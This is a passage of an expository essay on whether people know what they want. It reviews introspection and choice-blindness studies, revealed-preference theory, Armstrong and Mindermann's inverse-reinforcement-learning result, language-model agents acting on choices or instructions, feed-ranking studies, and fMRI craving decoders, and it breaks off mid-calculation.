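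Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that people may have been right that something else influenced them more. Critics added that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. A reanalysis of the job-applicant data with different statistics found that the readers did have some access to their reasons. The method also compares groups, so it can't show which individuals were wrong. If more people choose the right-hand stockings than chance would predict, position must have influenced some of them, but others would have picked that pair anyway and were right to deny its effect.

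These results concern how people explain their wants. A shopper can be wrong about why she wants the right-hand pair and still want it. But if a different table layout would have made her want another pair, her report that she wants this one is a poor guide to what she will want tomorrow.

### Defending a choice they did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to catch people giving false reasons for their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but three times he secretly handed over the other one. The researchers checked the reasons against the photograph that the person had pointed to seconds earlier.

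When Johansson and colleagues swapped photographs of faces that participants had chosen, the participants noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time. They noticed no more than 27 per cent even when they had unlimited time to choose and the faces looked quite different. Including swaps that people identified afterwards brought the overall total to at most 26 per cent. Independent raters found that people defended the swapped photographs with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the ones they had chosen. Some of the reasons fitted only the wrong face, such as a woman's dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, such as a smile that the woman in the swapped photograph did not have. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

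The same group found the same effect with food and drink in *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010). Shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, then tried their choice again after the researchers had secretly switched the contents of the containers. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the options were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

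Detection rates varied widely in later experiments. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that 88 people detected 40.5 per cent of 264 altered judgements, and detected more as the experiment went on. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents detected about 10 per cent of alterations at the time but about 55 per cent in retrospect, whereas children choosing toys detected at least half at the time. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants detected 18.9 per cent at the time and 60.9 per cent in total.

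The gap between the immediate and later figures suggests that some people notice a swap and say nothing, perhaps out of politeness or because they think they made a mistake themselves. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the 2005 experiment ruled this out. The interviewers asked increasingly pointed questions, then described a hypothetical experiment with swapped faces to the people who had noticed nothing. Of these people, 84 per cent were sure they would have spotted the swap, and many were surprised when the interviewers explained that they had missed one.

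Other people suspected that participants weren't paying attention or didn't care. Johansson and colleagues tracked eye movements in an earlier version of the experiment and found that people looked at the pictures both before and after choosing. In the jam and tea study, the researchers promised some shoppers their chosen product as a gift, but these shoppers detected no more switches than the others. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* also describes the effect as persisting after checks on attention, engagement and social influence.

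The strongest evidence against choice blindness came from Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs on a computer, swapped the chosen picture eight times and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants reported 56.4 per cent of the swaps at the time. After learning about the swaps, they looked through all the pairs again and picked out those they thought were affected. Across both kinds of report, they identified 92.1 per cent of the swaps, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they had not mentioned. Ten people had mentioned no swaps at the time, and nine of these said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had made up reasons for the wrong pictures.

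The experiment by Grassi and colleagues shows that researchers cannot assume people missed a swap just because they didn't mention it. It doesn't show that the earlier participants were pretending, because its swaps were easier to notice. Grassi and colleagues used no sleight of hand and showed each swapped picture for five seconds before asking for reasons. Some participants may have worked out which pictures were wrong only after learning about the trick, though the widened pupils make this unlikely for most of them. Grassi and colleagues also asked people to guess which photograph others had rated as more beautiful, so participants were not necessarily choosing the one they preferred.

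People will defend an option they did not choose, and this matters more than the exact rate when judging a conflict about wants. A person's failure to notice a swap doesn't make her original choice a false report, because she pointed to the face she preferred before anyone deceived her. She may also have had little preference to begin with. *People confabulate with high confidence* links confident but false justifications to decisions with weak internal support. The greater danger is that false feedback can change people's later preferences and even their voting intentions, as it did in experiments cited by Grassi and colleagues. If an app wrongly tells the smoker that she prefers menthol and asks her why, a fluent answer would not confirm that the app is right.

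### How much each feature counted

People are much more accurate when they describe how they weighed the features of an option. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch. Each option had nine features, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby. Participants then said how much each feature had counted in their choices.

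The researchers judged each person's report against weights calculated from that person's choices. In the simplest model, the value of a home is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight, and a computer finds the weights that best account for the choices. Other models allow for shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important feature. Morris and colleagues criticise researchers of the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone uses the full calculation, when only 40 per cent of their own participants did. Researchers who make that assumption could mark someone wrong for accurately describing a shortcut.

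The correlation between a person's reported and calculated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the averages were only slightly lower without them. People were less accurate about their overall method. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified the right combination of shortcuts, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

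Nisbett and Wilson complained in 1977 that studies of this kind rarely checked whether outsiders could do as well as the people reporting on themselves. Morris and colleagues did check, by showing other participants all of a person's choices and paying them to work out how she had made them. The choosers' own reports explained two to five times as much of the variation in the calculated weights as the outsiders' answers did. Outsiders who resembled the chooser in age, background and so on did no better than the rest, so the choosers were probably not relying only on ideas about how people like them decide. They seem to have had some direct knowledge of their own decisions.

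The finding would have surprised most specialists. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes. The mean prediction was 0.44, and only three people predicted 0.80. Senior academics were the least accurate, with a mean prediction of 0.32.

This is consistent with the stocking study. Morris and colleagues listed the features for people and told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, whereas nobody had told the shoppers that position might matter. People can know how much they care about a feature they are considering and still miss an influence that never occurred to them. Accuracy also ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and people who scored high on questionnaires about self-insight were no more accurate than others. The smoker's confidence that she knows herself well is therefore little reason to believe her.

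The study bears more directly on wants than the work on reasons does, because a weight measures how much someone values something. But the study tested people's reports against their own choices. It therefore shows that people can describe the preferences they act on in a controlled task, but not whether they would endorse those preferences.

### Whom they find attractive

People often state a preference long before they meet the options. Psychologists have studied such preferences by asking people what they want in a partner and then measuring their attraction to actual people. In 2008 Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel reported that the preferences speed-daters stated beforehand did not predict whom they desired at the event. Other researchers got different results, perhaps partly because they studied different kinds of relationship.

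Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the matter in *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*. They published their plan in advance and tested 10,358 people in 43 countries. People judged real partners or potential partners more positively if those partners matched their stated ideals, whether or not they were already in a relationship. With so many participants, even a weak effect would be statistically significant, so this result alone shows that stated ideals carry some information, but not that they predict attraction well.

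Some of the errors were in a consistent direction. Eastwick and colleagues compared how important people said a trait was with how strongly it predicted their judgements. Both sexes underestimated the importance of good looks, and women did so more than men. Men also underestimated how much a partner's earning potential mattered to them, while women overestimated it.

A woman who says that looks matter little in a partner may be reporting what she judges worth having, whereas her attraction to a handsome man is a felt desire. The study shows that she should not use that judgment to predict her attraction, but this is not enough to conclude that people don't know what they want in a partner.

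### What they will enjoy later

People also make mistakes when they predict their own feelings, which psychologists call affective forecasting. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked young academics how happy they would be after their university decided whether to give them a permanent post. They expected a refusal to make them much less happy for several years. But former colleagues who had been refused were about as happy as those who had succeeded. The researchers measured that happiness by asking the former colleagues, so the evidence against the forecasts was also self-reported.

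Linda Levine and colleagues objected in 2012 that such studies often ask mismatched questions. Researchers ask people how they will feel about an event, then compare their answers with how happy others feel in general. When Levine's group made the questions match, people forecast their feelings about the event more accurately. Gilbert and Timothy Wilson disputed this interpretation, so the usual size of the forecasting error is uncertain.

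People also predict their wants less accurately when they will be in a different state later, as with the flight attendants who do not crave a cigarette until the plane is about to land. Michael Sayette and colleagues found in 2008 that smokers who were not craving a cigarette underestimated how much they would value one during a craving. Smokers who made the forecast during a craving were more accurate.

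Other people's experience can help a person predict what she will enjoy when her imagination fails. In a 2009 experiment by Gilbert's group, women predicted how much they would enjoy a short date with a man. Their predictions were more accurate when they knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him than when they had his photograph and profile. An observer with records of how similar people felt may therefore predict a person's enjoyment better than she can. As in the ice cream example, the observer's prediction would correct only her expectation of enjoyment.

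### What friends know better

Friends are observers too, and they have years of evidence. In 2010, Simine Vazire asked 165 people to rate their own personalities, had friends and strangers rate them too, and compared all the ratings with how the people behaved in a set of tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and similar traits, while friends were the best judges of their intelligence and creativity. All three groups did about equally well on traits such as talkativeness.

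Vazire's explanation is that others cannot easily see anxiety, whereas people have a stake in believing they are clever. Her study measured traits, not wants. Still, it suggests that a friend has little advantage over the smoker in judging her craving, which is hard to see, but might be a better judge of whether she is really trying to quit, since she would like to think she is. Even if friends judge character well, relatives may not be able to guess what a patient would want from her doctors.

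### Accuracy by kind of report

The table lists the evidence in the order of the questions someone might ask. The entry for present wants is based more on the lack of evidence against people's reports of what they want now than on direct tests of those reports.

| Kind of report | Typical accuracy | Conditions that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| A felt want now | Probably high, but nobody has an independent criterion | Social pressure to claim or deny the want |
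| A change in one's readiness to act | Often missed | Strong cues that change behaviour without a noticeable change in feeling |
| The reason for a choice | High if the cause is obvious, close to nil if it is not | Cues that nobody suspects; leading questions about a plausible cause |
| Which option one chose, after a secret swap | From about 10 to 65 per cent of swaps reported at once, often more later | Reluctance to contradict the experimenter; weak preferences; leading questions that treat the wrong option as the choice |
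| The weight given to each feature | Correlations of about 0.6 to 0.9 with weights calculated from choices | Probably features that the person has not thought about |
| What one wants in a partner | Better than chance, with consistent errors about looks and earnings | Judging in the abstract, before meeting anyone |
| What one will enjoy later | Uncertain; people may exaggerate how strong or lasting a feeling will be | Unfamiliar options; a different state, such as craving, when the time comes |

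## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Since people describe some of their wants badly, an observer might do better to ignore what they say and watch what they choose. The economist Paul Samuelson developed a formal way of doing this in the 1930s and 1940s. If a person takes one thing when she could have had another, economists say she has revealed a preference for the thing she took.

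Suppose a woman says she wants to diet. She eats in the same canteen every day, and an observer writes down which desserts are on offer and which one she takes.

| Day | On offer | She takes | Revealed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Cake, fruit | Cake | Cake over fruit |
| Tuesday | Fruit, yoghurt | Fruit | Fruit over yoghurt |
| Wednesday | Cake, yoghurt | Cake | Cake over yoghurt |

These choices fit a single ranking, with cake first, fruit second and yoghurt last. The observer can use it to predict that she will take cake when all three are on offer. If she had taken yoghurt on Wednesday, the observer could have told that her choices were inconsistent, because no ranking puts cake above fruit, fruit above yoghurt and yoghurt above cake.

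A person's choice shows what she wants only if she knew what the options were, noticed them all and took the one she meant to take. Someone who took another dish instead of fruit may have thought the fruit was tinned, or missed it because it stood behind the till, or picked up the wrong plate. An observer who ignored these possibilities would also wrongly conclude that Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who mostly chose from the right-hand end of a row of identical stockings, preferred one pair to others exactly like it.

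The economist Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that people's choices can differ from their preferences even when nobody makes a mistake. In his example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and is annoyed when the second takes the large apple. The second boy asks which one he would have taken. The first says he would have taken the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since he got the small one. The first boy would have chosen the small apple out of politeness, even though he preferred the large one. Sen used the word "commitment" for when people knowingly choose what is worse for them because they think they ought to.

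An economist could reply that the first boy prefers being polite with a small apple to being rude with a large one. That makes his choice consistent again, but the economist now has to know how the boy saw his options, and the easiest way to find out is to ask him. Similarly, if a colleague baked Monday's cake, the woman in the canteen may have eaten it to avoid hurting his feelings, and the table would not show that.

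### Why the same behaviour fits opposite wants

Watching her for longer would not fully solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that even a complete record of what someone does in every situation fits any goal, unless the observer assumes something about how she makes decisions. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer program infers a person's goals from her behaviour, but their proof also applies to a human observer.

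One way to model a person is with two components, a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much she wants to take it. The planner, p, turns those numbers into behaviour, and it includes all her good sense, biases and lapses. Her policy, π, is what she actually does in each situation. A planner and reward function fit her if the planner, applied to the reward function, produces her policy, or p(R) = π. The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

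At least four accounts fit a woman who takes cake whenever the canteen offers cake and fruit:

| Account | Value of cake | Value of fruit | How she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake lover | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever she values most |
| Perverse dieter | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever she values least |
| Rule-follower | 0 | 0 | Takes cake, whatever its value |
| Tempted dieter | 0.4, at once | 0.6, later | Halves any value that comes later, then takes the higher |

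The tempted dieter values the fruit more because it is good for her health, but at the counter she weighs it at 0.3 instead of 0.6 and chooses the cake. Most people who knew her would probably give this account. The other three are versions of what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate accounts, which anyone can construct from a record of behaviour without understanding the person.

The perverse account always exists, because any planner p has an opposite, −p, which does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Applying −p to −R therefore produces the same behaviour as applying p to R, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. This means that for every account that fits her behaviour, another fits it equally well and gives her exactly the opposite wants. The rule-follower's planner ignores rewards, so it produces the same behaviour with any reward function.

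Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write out the account. By that measure the degenerate accounts are close to the simplest possible, because any account that fits her behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, and a degenerate account needs little more. Turning an account into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether she wants cake or wants to avoid it.

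They also argued that the account most people would find reasonable is more complicated than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. They offered this as a conjecture, and it is the weaker part of their case, because a very complicated account can still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. The result about opposite wants does not depend on the conjecture.

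In practice, a helper might act on the wrong account of what the woman wants. If every goal remains possible, then whatever the helper does for her, some goal would make her loss at least half as bad as the worst possible loss.

In practice nobody takes the perverse dieter seriously, and people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as a sensible way to pursue them, and argue that people cannot have learned these from observation alone. But the assumptions vary. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people changed their minds about which of two answers was rational after hearing an argument. So two observers who both dismiss the perverse dieter might well disagree about whether the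 woman is a cake lover or a tempted dieter.

One of Armstrong's readers objected that the proof concerns abstract pairs of planners and rewards, and that simplicity might still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who is perversely incompetent at pursuing a bad one. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong (2019) replied that having a preference is not a fact about the world but an interpretation that people choose for some purpose. That goes further than the proof requires. If wanting means the pull of a cue, there is a fact about whether the cue draws a person's attention and effort, even if we can't infer it from her choices alone. His reply is more plausible for a question such as whether she wants the cake or the diet overall.

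Other critics doubt that there is a single reward function to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the assumption that people approximately maximise anything, and points out that they may hold values that cannot be measured against each other, or form preferences only when someone asks. It proposes using models that allow for both possibilities instead. If the woman has never weighed her health against her pleasure, the numbers in the table do not describe anything in her.

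### Which assumption breaks the tie

Researchers who write programs to infer goals usually assume that people choose well apart from random slips. In a common version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value, so that

P(cake) = e^V(cake) / (e^V(cake) + e^V(fruit)).

If the woman takes cake on nine days out of ten, the value of cake must exceed that of fruit by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. A program that uses this formula will therefore report that she strongly prefers cake. It can treat the one day of fruit as a slip, but the formula doesn't allow for a mistake that she makes repeatedly. It therefore rules out, before anyone looks at the data, the possibility that she is a dieter who usually gives in to temptation.

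Her statement that she wants to diet would not by itself help an observer choose among the four accounts. Speaking is behaviour, so a complete record of her behaviour already includes the statement, and an observer can extend all four accounts to explain it. The cake lover might say it to please her doctor, and the rule-follower might have a rule for saying it.

The woman's statement that she wants to avoid cake helps the observer choose among the four accounts only if the observer assumes it is true. That assumption rules out the cake lover, who has no wish to avoid cake, and the rule-follower, who wants nothing. It does not rule out the perverse dieter, who wants to avoid cake but always does what she values least. The observer can rule her out by also trusting what the woman says about the rest of her life. A perverse dieter would carry an umbrella because she hoped to get wet, but this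 woman says she is glad to be dry. Only the tempted dieter is left.

An observer who concludes that she really wants the cake is therefore assuming that she is good at choosing what she wants. Her choices cannot support that assumption, because they would look the same if it were false. Her report may still be wrong, but her eating cake is not evidence against it until the observer gives an independent reason to think that she chooses well in canteens.

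Trusting everything she says would go too far the other way, since no model could then correct her. The LessWrong post *Normative assumptions* considers using many kinds of human statement to choose between accounts of what someone wants that fit their behaviour equally well. An earlier post in the series, also titled *Normative assumptions*, deals only with regret. If the woman says every afternoon that she regrets the cake, assuming that stated regret is often correct narrows the possibilities. But people sometimes express regret they do not feel, and a helper who trusted all of it might arrange her life so that she had nothing to regret. The post suggests asking people in which situations their regret is likely to be genuine. Experiments on self-report give more reason to trust what she says about her considered aim than what she says about why she chose the cake.

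A third source of evidence would be the process that produced the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that his cards are better. She acts the same way in both cases but reasons differently, which is one reason to look at brain activity as well as choices.

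Economists have found a way to use people's statements without assuming that the statements are true. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, give the example of asking job-seekers how likely they would be to accept various jobs. One says 90 per cent for every job, while another says 90 per cent for high-wage jobs and 10 per cent for the others. Both may exaggerate, but their answers still show that the second cares more about wages. Researchers can then compare the actual choices of people who gave similar answers.

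Méango and colleagues compared what Americans under 65 expected to do with what they later did. The participants had estimated their chances of still working in two years if their health was good or bad. Their answers implied that poor health would raise the probability of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Their actual choices two years later implied a smaller effect, and combining the two kinds of data gave a result close to the one from actual choices. This suggests that people overestimated how much poor health would change what they did, as long as their answers captured the relevant differences between them. The result corrects a forecast about work but does not show whether those who kept working wanted to.

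### Choices compared with written instructions

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people's choices or their words are more useful to someone who has to choose for them. They asked people in the United States to make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries with different prizes and odds. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices on their behalf. Participants could look back at their choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves.

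Ellis and Huang kept 267 of the 296 people who finished, excluding six whose instructions were useless and 23 who had pasted in text. For each person, they gave one AI agent the first 13 choices and another the written instructions, and had both predict the 13 new choices. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. Participants had good reason to take the task seriously, because their bonus could depend on the lotteries either agent picked for them.

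The agent with the choices predicted 74 per cent of the new choices correctly, and the agent with the instructions predicted 71 per cent. The difference is statistically reliable but small. An agent that knew nothing about the person predicted 65 per cent correctly, because many people choose alike, so the choices added nine points and the instructions six. The first two agents disagreed about a quarter of the time. Each lottery problem had only two options, so one of them was always right when they disagreed. The three-point lead means that the agent with the choices was right in only about 56 per cent of those disagreements. That would be a weak reason to set aside someone's instructions in a particular case.

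An agent that saw only two of a person's choices did as well as the one with the instructions, as long as the choices were difficult or of a kind that tends to expose departures from standard economic theory. Two easy choices were not enough, presumably because nearly everyone makes them the same way.

People seem to have found it hard to put their preferences into words. When Ellis and Huang had Claude write instructions based on each person's first 13 choices, an agent using those instructions predicted 73 per cent of the new choices, which was statistically indistinguishable from using the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the instructions people wrote themselves. Morris and colleagues had given their participants a list of a home's features, and the participants could say quite accurately how much each one had mattered to them.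 People may know more about their preferences than they manage to write down without such a list.

Choices had the biggest advantage over instructions for people whose preferences were hardest to summarise. Some people prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. Under standard theory, dividing both probabilities by four should not change which option they prefer, but it often does. Both agents did worse for people who showed patterns like this more often, and the drop was larger for the agent with the instructions.

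The results also varied widely between people. The choices worked better for 46 per cent of participants, the instructions for 28 per cent, and the two did equally well for the rest. When participants had to say which agent they wanted to act for them, 56 per cent of those without a tie picked the one that turned out to be better, which was not significantly more than the half expected from guessing. Most had picked the agent they believed was at least as good, so their mistake was in what they believed about the agents. Asking someone whether to trust her choices or her words is therefore not a reliable way to decide between them.

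Ellis and Huang got similar results with another language model, GPT-5.4. But the two models differed when they had both the choices and the instructions and these pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 49 per cent. An AI system that uses both kinds of evidence therefore has some built-in tendency in how it weighs them, and its users may not know what that tendency is.

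The study used later choices as the criterion throughout, which limits its relevance to disputes over what someone wants. If someone takes risks that she later regrets, and takes them again in the second round, an agent that copies her gets full marks, while an agent that followed her written instruction to be careful would lose marks for doing what she asked. This matters little for lotteries, where people rarely have such inner conflicts, but it would matter a great deal for the smoker or the dieter. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her statements and choices diverge, for example because she gives too much weight to the present.

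### What people click on and what they say they want to see

Social media companies infer wants from behaviour on a huge scale. Most of them rank posts by predicted engagement, which is how likely a user is to click on a post, share it, reply to it or linger over it. This treats engagement as a revealed preference for seeing more posts like it.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the posts Twitter's ranking algorithm selected with what users said they wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users of Twitter, now called X, and collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about each post whether the person wanted to see posts like it.

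People rated the posts chosen by Twitter's algorithm very slightly higher overall than the recent ones, by 0.06 of a standard deviation, but they rated its political posts lower, by 0.18. Its political posts were also much angrier. Milli and colleagues point out that Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent and stated wants support different conclusions about political posts. Both differences in ratings are small, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

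They then simulated a feed that ranked the same twenty or so posts by what each person had said. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps, mostly because it dropped posts from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. So people's statements were not simply more high-minded than their clicks. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found no such narrowing when young adults arranged a news feed to suit themselves. Their feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than a random ordering did, but kept a similar level of exposure to opposing views. This may be partly because many of those interviewed supported neither party.

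Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggest why engagement can conflict with what people say they want. They asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts that people followed tended to match their stated values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended slightly against their stated values, with an average correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study the Republicans' correlation was slightly positive.

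Replies may explain this. The posts that people liked or reposted generally matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and those that Democrats replied to went slightly against their values. People often reply to a post because they disagree with it. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. It may therefore have counted arguments as a sign of enthusiasm and shown people more posts to argue with, which would bring more replies. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

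If they are right, the conflict in these feeds is only partly between what people say and what they do. Following an account and reposting are also things people do, and they match what people say. The model treated a reply as expressing a want in the same way as a like does, which is a mistake about how wants produce behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar error with advertising: a system shows people manipulative adverts and, when they buy the product, infers that they like it.

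Better questions can also make people's statements about what they want more useful. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants whose feeds were built from an interview about their preferences favoured the new feed 48 per cent of the time and a baseline feed 29 per cent of the time, and had no preference otherwise. Participants who set out their preferences through a structured manual procedure divided almost evenly. As in the lottery experiment, people who seem not to know what they want may partly be having trouble expressing it.

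Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, compared recommending what people actually want to read with recommending what they ideally want to read. They asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read various news articles, and trained models to predict both answers from the articles a person was inclined to read or save. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new people. Some got the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, some got the one they would ideally most want to read, and the rest got a random one. For 2,504 people in the first two groups, the models' top "actual" and "ideal" articles were different. The "actual" model was more likely to recommend an article about a celebrity paternity scandal, for example, and the "ideal" model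 was more likely to recommend one with personal finance tips.

When the recommendations differed, 52 per cent of people chose to read the article matched to their actual preference, and 40 per cent chose the one matched to their ideal preference. Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. On a seven-point scale, people enjoyed the "actual" articles more, by 4.02 to 3.52. But the "ideal" articles left them feeling better off, by 3.91 to 3.20, and more satisfied that they had spent their time well, by 4.26 to 3.87. They were also willing to pay more for the "ideal" service and slightly more inclined to use it again.

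Khambatta and colleagues gave their paper a title that implies the "ideal" recommendations were better overall, though they accept that each kind has its strengths. Some people may have said that the finance article did them good because it is the sort of article that ought to. Both models were trained on what people said, so the study compares two self-reports rather than a report with behaviour. The "actual" model was the better guide to what people wanted if we judge by clicks or enjoyment, and the "ideal" model was better if we judge by whether people felt better off. A company that scores its model only by clicks has therefore already chosen to count only the wants that lead to clicks.

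## Inferring what someone wants from brain activity

Brain scanning is attractive mainly because an observer who could follow the thinking behind a choice, such as Alice's call in the poker game, might be able to tell what she wanted from it. Most of the research uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen to estimate how active each part of the brain is. Blood flow sometimes increases for reasons other than the activity of neurons, as Chandler explains in *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025), so even this first step is an inference. Inferring a want then requires a decoder, a statistical model that maps measured brain activity to a mental state.

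### How researchers build a decoder

One example is the Neurobiological Craving Signature, which Koban, Wager and Kober (2023) introduced in *A neuromarker for drug and food craving distinguishes drug users from non-users*. They first had to choose a mental state, craving, and a way to produce it in a scanner. Researchers usually induce craving with pictures or sounds, and sometimes with the drug itself, according to *Craving Prediction From fMRI Drug Cue Reactivity in Methamphetamine Use Disorder*. Koban and colleagues showed people pictures of drugs and appetising food, and asked them to rate how strongly they craved what they saw. Each numerical rating served as the label for the corresponding recording of brain activity.

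A recording divides the brain into many thousands of small volumes and gives the activity in each one. To fit the decoder, a computer looks for a weight for each volume, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the rating:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ is the activity in the first volume and w₁ is its weight. With so many weights, the computer can nearly always find a combination that fits the recordings it started with, so the weights need to be tested on people whose data it has not used. Koban and colleagues had data on 99 people from three studies, including users of cigarettes, alcohol and cocaine. When they tested the signature on people left out of the fitting, it predicted craving ratings much better than chance. By comparing a person's scores for drug pictures and food pictures, they could also tell drug users from non-users with 82 per cent accuracy.

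The 82 per cent figure measures how well the scores sort people into users and non-users, not how often the signature is right about whether someone craves a cigarette. The participants could have told the researchers themselves whether they were users.

### What the labels can support

Suppose the smoker rates her craving at zero and the signature gives her a high score. The researchers built the signature to reproduce people's ratings, so by that standard the high score is an error. They could call it a discovery that she craves more than she reports only if they had some other standard for measuring craving. The signature's success with other people doesn't provide one, because it shows that scores and ratings usually agree, but not which is more accurate when they differ.

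The signature could also reproduce errors in the ratings used to train it. If most smokers understate their cravings by a point, a decoder fitted to their ratings will understate cravings too. If people look more closely at pictures of things they crave, some of the decoder's weights may reflect looking rather than craving. A decoder can sometimes be more accurate than the ratings used to build it, for instance because random errors across many people cancel out, but researchers need separate evidence that this has happened.

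Later behavior is one source of such evidence. In *The neurobiological cravings signature (NCS) as a predictive neuromarker of clinical outcomes*, Löfberg, Harp and colleagues (2026) applied the signature to 39 patients with alcohol dependence. The patients had just finished three weeks of magnetic brain stimulation, which did not affect their drinking. In the scanner, they matched pictures of alcoholic and non-alcoholic drinks. Over the next 12 weeks, 19 of the 20 patients with higher scores returned to heavy drinking, compared with 11 of the 19 with lower scores. The scores also predicted levels of a blood marker of alcohol consumption, so the result does not depend entirely on what patients reported.

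The score ranks patients fairly well. If we picked one patient who relapsed and one who did not, the first would have the higher score about 79 per cent of the time. The score is less useful for classifying individuals. With the best cut-off, it correctly classified 20 of the 30 patients who relapsed and seven of the nine who did not, or 27 of 39 overall. Predicting that every patient would relapse would have been correct for 30.

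It is also unclear how much the scan added to asking patients directly. Their answers to a craving questionnaire fell just short of significantly predicting relapse. Adding those answers to the signature did not improve the prediction, and the signature's own effect was then no longer significant either. Löfberg and colleagues conclude that the scan contains information that the reports lack, but with so few patients, the results are also compatible with the two measuring much the same thing. Relapse also shows what a patient did, which may not be what she wanted.

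In another group of patients, the signature and the reports diverged. Wiers, Manza and colleagues (2024), in *Ketogenic diet reduces a neurobiological craving signature*, studied 33 people in hospital for alcohol detoxification, who ate either a high-fat, low-carbohydrate diet or a standard American one for three weeks. Those on the high-fat diet said they wanted the pictured drinks less and less as the weeks passed. Their signature scores were lower than the other group's throughout but did not fall over time, and across all the patients, the scores did not correlate with the ratings.

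Wiers and colleagues suggest that the signature may miss desire that wasn't triggered by a picture. This doesn't explain much, because the ratings were also about pictures, although the patients gave them after leaving the scanner. Patients might have exaggerated their progress to please the doctors, but they did not know which diet they were on, and only one group reported a decline. Another possible explanation is that the signature compared responses to alcohol with responses to food, while the ratings compared alcohol with neutral pictures. These data don't show whether the ratings or the signature measured the patients' craving more accurately.

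### Reasoning backwards from a pattern

When researchers induce a craving and then measure brain activity, they learn what activity tends to accompany craving. A technician who sees that activity and concludes that the smoker has a craving is reasoning in the opposite direction, which is called reverse inference. This is safe only if the activity rarely occurs without the craving. Chandler compares it to reading a smile. People usually smile when amused, but they also smile under stress, so a smile does not prove amusement.

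Suppose that a pattern appears in 90 per cent of people who want something and in 30 per cent of people who do not, and that 20 per cent of people want it. Out of 1,000 people, 200 want it, and 180 of them have the pattern. The other 800 do not want it, but 240 of them have the pattern too. So of the 420 people with the pattern, only 180 want the thing. The chance that someone with the pattern wants it is

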